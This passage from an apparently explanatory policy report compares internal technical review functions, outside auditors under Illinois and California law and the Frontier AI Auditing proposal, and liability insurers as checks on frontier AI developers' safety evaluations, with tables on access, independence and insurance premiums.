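| What the reviewer checks | Compliance with the Act and the developer's framework | Controls needed to comply with state law | Whether controls and monitoring work |
| Who does it | Outside auditor, every year | Registered auditor, if the developer hires one | Internal team and outside auditor |
| Who pays | Developer | Usually the developer | Not specified, presumably the developer |
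| Who sees the report | State and public, with redactions | Developer | Board committee |
| Legal consequence | Fines for the developer | Auditor can lose its registration | None |

### A proposal for deeper audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a more demanding version before any of these arrangements appeared. Private auditors would verify developers' claims about safety and security and judge their practices against relevant standards. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction. They would examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm even if the developer never releases it.

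The proposal sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) according to how much confidence they justify. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, as the minimum for all frontier AI. Their near-term goal for the leading developers is AAL-2, which requires auditors to use more non-public information and rely less on the company's own statements. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible for now. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

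The levels matter because, in the invented review, an auditor would find the invalid runs by reading the transcripts but miss them by relying on the evaluation team's summary. To rule out deception, the auditor would also have to check records of computer use, which the company itself keeps, to establish that the team had not run another 40 tests and deleted the results.

Depending on the level of the audit, auditors could see the inner workings of models, training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records, and interview staff. The company might show some sensitive documents to only a few of them, on its premises. The auditors would choose their own measures, and the company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The auditors would state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and the conclusion would expire when those conditions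 were no longer met.

Brundage and colleagues propose stricter independence rules than those in Illinois. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms that make it harder for a developer to shop for a lenient firm, and wait before moving to or from a developer. Illinois has no waiting period and does not limit how many years in a row a developer can use the same firm. Brundage and colleagues also want a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the US body that oversees auditors of listed companies.

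Several of the paper's authors work at organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain from a larger market for audits. They also know from experience what developers withhold. The proposal is weakest on how auditors would be paid. Its summary calls for an urgent search for alternatives to payment by developers, but does not choose one.

### Why some would rather rely on insurers

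The AI Frontiers essay argues that letting developers select and pay their verifiers undermines the whole approach, because a verifier with high standards may lose business to one with lower standards. Evidence from US insurers supports this concern, since their reserves served managers' interests more often when the insurers used more permissive outside actuaries.

The essay's alternative is to require developers to buy liability insurance, which pays the people a company harms. Like an auditor, the insurer receives its fee from the developer. But if it underestimates the danger, it has to pay claims from its own capital, whereas an auditor who wrongly approves a model may lose its reputation. The insurer can charge a risky developer more, require safeguards, inspect the company or refuse to cover it.

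Insurance can also create moral hazard, making companies less careful because somebody else pays for part of the damage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) sets out when an insurer's checks are likely to outweigh this effect. The first step is to ask whether the company was already taking too little care. It might have been, because it would go bankrupt long before it had paid for all the harm. A developer with assets of $50 billion that caused $500 billion of damage would pay for only a tenth of it. Trout's other reasons are the race for market share and the overconfidence of founders.

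Insurers have a mixed record of reducing risk. They have funded safety research, enforced safety codes and audited their customers' risk management, but they have also underpriced policies to win customers and encouraged companies to tick boxes or hide information. Trout concludes that insurance works best for catastrophes that harm people other than the insured company's customers, because those people can't take their business elsewhere as customers can.

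For AI, Trout therefore recommends a legal requirement to insure only against catastrophic risks, which would lead to one specialised insurer for a few major developers. The insurer would ideally be a mutual, owned by its policyholders. Developers could not use a captive that insures only its own group, because the risk would stay inside the company. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, but it did not fund the article.

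A mutual insurer would give developers a reason to check one another, since each would help pay for the others' catastrophes. But the developers would also own the insurer that checks them, and they might not want rivals to see their test results.

### Can insurers price the risk?

Insurers would have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base a price, and some may not want the business. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to rule on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies.

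Even a correctly priced premium might give a developer little reason to be more careful. Suppose a developer buys $1 billion of cover and the insurer estimates a 0.5% chance per year of having to pay all of it. The expected claim is $5 million a year. If the insurer keeps the whole $1 billion available and its investors want an extra 6% a year for putting it at risk, that adds $60 million. The premium is then about $65 million, most of which does not depend on how careful the developer is.

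| Chance of a full claim | Premium if the insurer holds $1 billion | Premium if the insurer holds $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | $62.5 million | $14.5 million |
| 0.5% | $65 million | $17 million |
| 1% | $70 million | $22 million |

A developer that halved its risk from 0.5% to 0.25% would save $2.5 million a year, which is less than the $4.5 million cost of 15 technical reviewers at $300,000 each. The last column shows an insurer that also covers storms and fires and can use the same capital for all these risks, because they rarely cause losses together. Its premium would fall by a larger percentage, but the saving is the same $2.5 million. The specialised insurer that Trout recommends would be less diversified, though it could buy reinsurance. It would have to influence developers mainly through its inspections and conditions.

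The policy limit also weakens the insurer's incentive to prevent the largest losses, because with cover of $1 billion it loses the same amount whether the damage is $1 billion or $100 billion. The insurer also pays only if the developer is liable, and victims of an engineered pathogen might never prove which model helped create it or that the developer was careless. Trout finds that insurance works best where the law makes the developer pay without proof of fault, or makes it the only party liable.

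These doubts apply less to cyberattacks than to pandemics, where the price would mostly reflect the insurer's own guess. An EU insurer that sold such cover would face this problem internally, because its actuarial function would have to give an opinion on whether premiums under its overall underwriting policy were sufficient. The actuaries would then need to know whether a claim of "below the threshold" was true, so insurance would increase demand for technical review of AI evaluations.

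### What each kind of reviewer is good at

The table compares an internal function with the legal protections described earlier, an outside auditor on the Illinois model, and a liability insurer.

| | Internal function | Outside auditor | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Daily, to files and staff | Relevant files, during the audit | What the policy entitles it to see |
| Expertise | Knows the company's models | Can compare several companies | Knows risk and claims, must hire evaluators |
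| Independence | Depends on its employer | Depends on its client | Has its own money at stake, up to the limit |
| Speed | Before each release | Yearly | At renewal, or when the policy requires notice |
| Accountability | To the board | To the state and public, through its report | To its owners and its supervisor |

The internal function's clearest advantages are access and speed. Access usually brings speed, because a reviewer who already knows the test environment can check a new model in days. Outsiders can close some of the gap if they are embedded in the company, as in the pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI, but those pilots depend on what the developer allows.

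An outsider matters most when the company is under pressure. Among US insurers, the choice between in-house and outside actuaries mattered most at weak, unlisted companies. By analogy, an AI developer's own reviewers may be reliable in an ordinary year and least reliable when a competitor has just released a better model and investors are waiting for a response. Managers are also most likely to look for a lenient auditor at such a time, so someone else should choose the auditor, such as the board committee in the Accord or, better, a regulator.

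None of the three would have an advantage in expertise, because they would all recruit from the same small pool of evaluators. Separate teams could share some work, such as checking a widely used benchmark, and still judge a particular model independently.

### Insurers use several layers

Insurers can have both internal and external checks. The actuarial function works alongside internal audit, the supervisor and, under the revised Directive, an external auditor. Ireland also has a reviewing actuary.

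| In insurance | Main contribution | Nearest counterpart for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Actuarial function | Questions the estimate while the board can still change it | Internal team in the White House Accord (voluntary) |
| Internal audit | Checks whether the other controls work | Assurance role in the EU Code of Practice |
| External auditor | Gives outsiders an opinion on published figures | Yearly audit in Illinois |
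| Supervisor | Can demand changes or withdraw the licence | EU AI Office and state regulators, with narrower powers |

An outside audit adds to the work of an internal function only if it catches faults the function misses. Suppose the function misses 30% of serious faults in a developer's tests and the auditor misses half. If their mistakes are unrelated, 15% of the faults get past both. If the auditor reads only the function's summary and therefore misses everything the function missed, 30% get past both, and the audit adds nothing. An auditor should rerun or regrade some tests before reading the function's conclusions.

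### What an internal function could add to each proposal

In Illinois, the function would write an opinion on each model before release, and the auditor could check whether managers had followed its advice. That could be more useful than checking compliance with a vague framework. If the function refused in writing to confirm that a model was "below the threshold", the developer would also find it hard to claim later that it had made that statement in good faith. Members of the function would probably count as "covered employees", whom the Act protects from retaliation if they report a violation or a serious danger to the state. They would still need protection when they disagree with managers about less serious matters, such as a scoring rule.

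California's law lets the developer decide whether to hire an auditor. A function that reported to the board could recommend an audit when it lacked the expertise to judge a result, for example in biology, and managers would have to explain why if they refused. The function would also keep the test records that an auditor needs. The working groups that SB 813 requires, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, could agree on what those records should contain.

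The Accord already provides for an internal team, so the companies could turn that team into a technical review function without a new law. They would have to give it access to raw results and independence from managers. The board committee could publish how many of the team's recommendations it had rejected, which would take little effort and would show whether the commitment had any effect.

For the deeper audits that Brundage and colleagues propose, the function could monitor the conditions that an auditor's conclusion depends on. If the auditor had tested a model without internet access and the developer later added it, the function would know that day and could tell the auditor that the conclusion no longer applied. The auditor would have to test the function's own work periodically, or the higher levels of assurance would again depend on the company's word.

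An insurer would benefit from the function's comparison of success rates before and after release, the closest thing to a claims record that a developer can offer. The policy could require the developer to hand over every opinion, even those the board rejected. But if a critical opinion raised the premium immediately, managers would have a new reason to press the function for a milder one. The insurer could reduce that pressure by fixing the premium for the year, giving the developer time to correct the fault, and refusing to pay claims if the developer had concealed an opinion.
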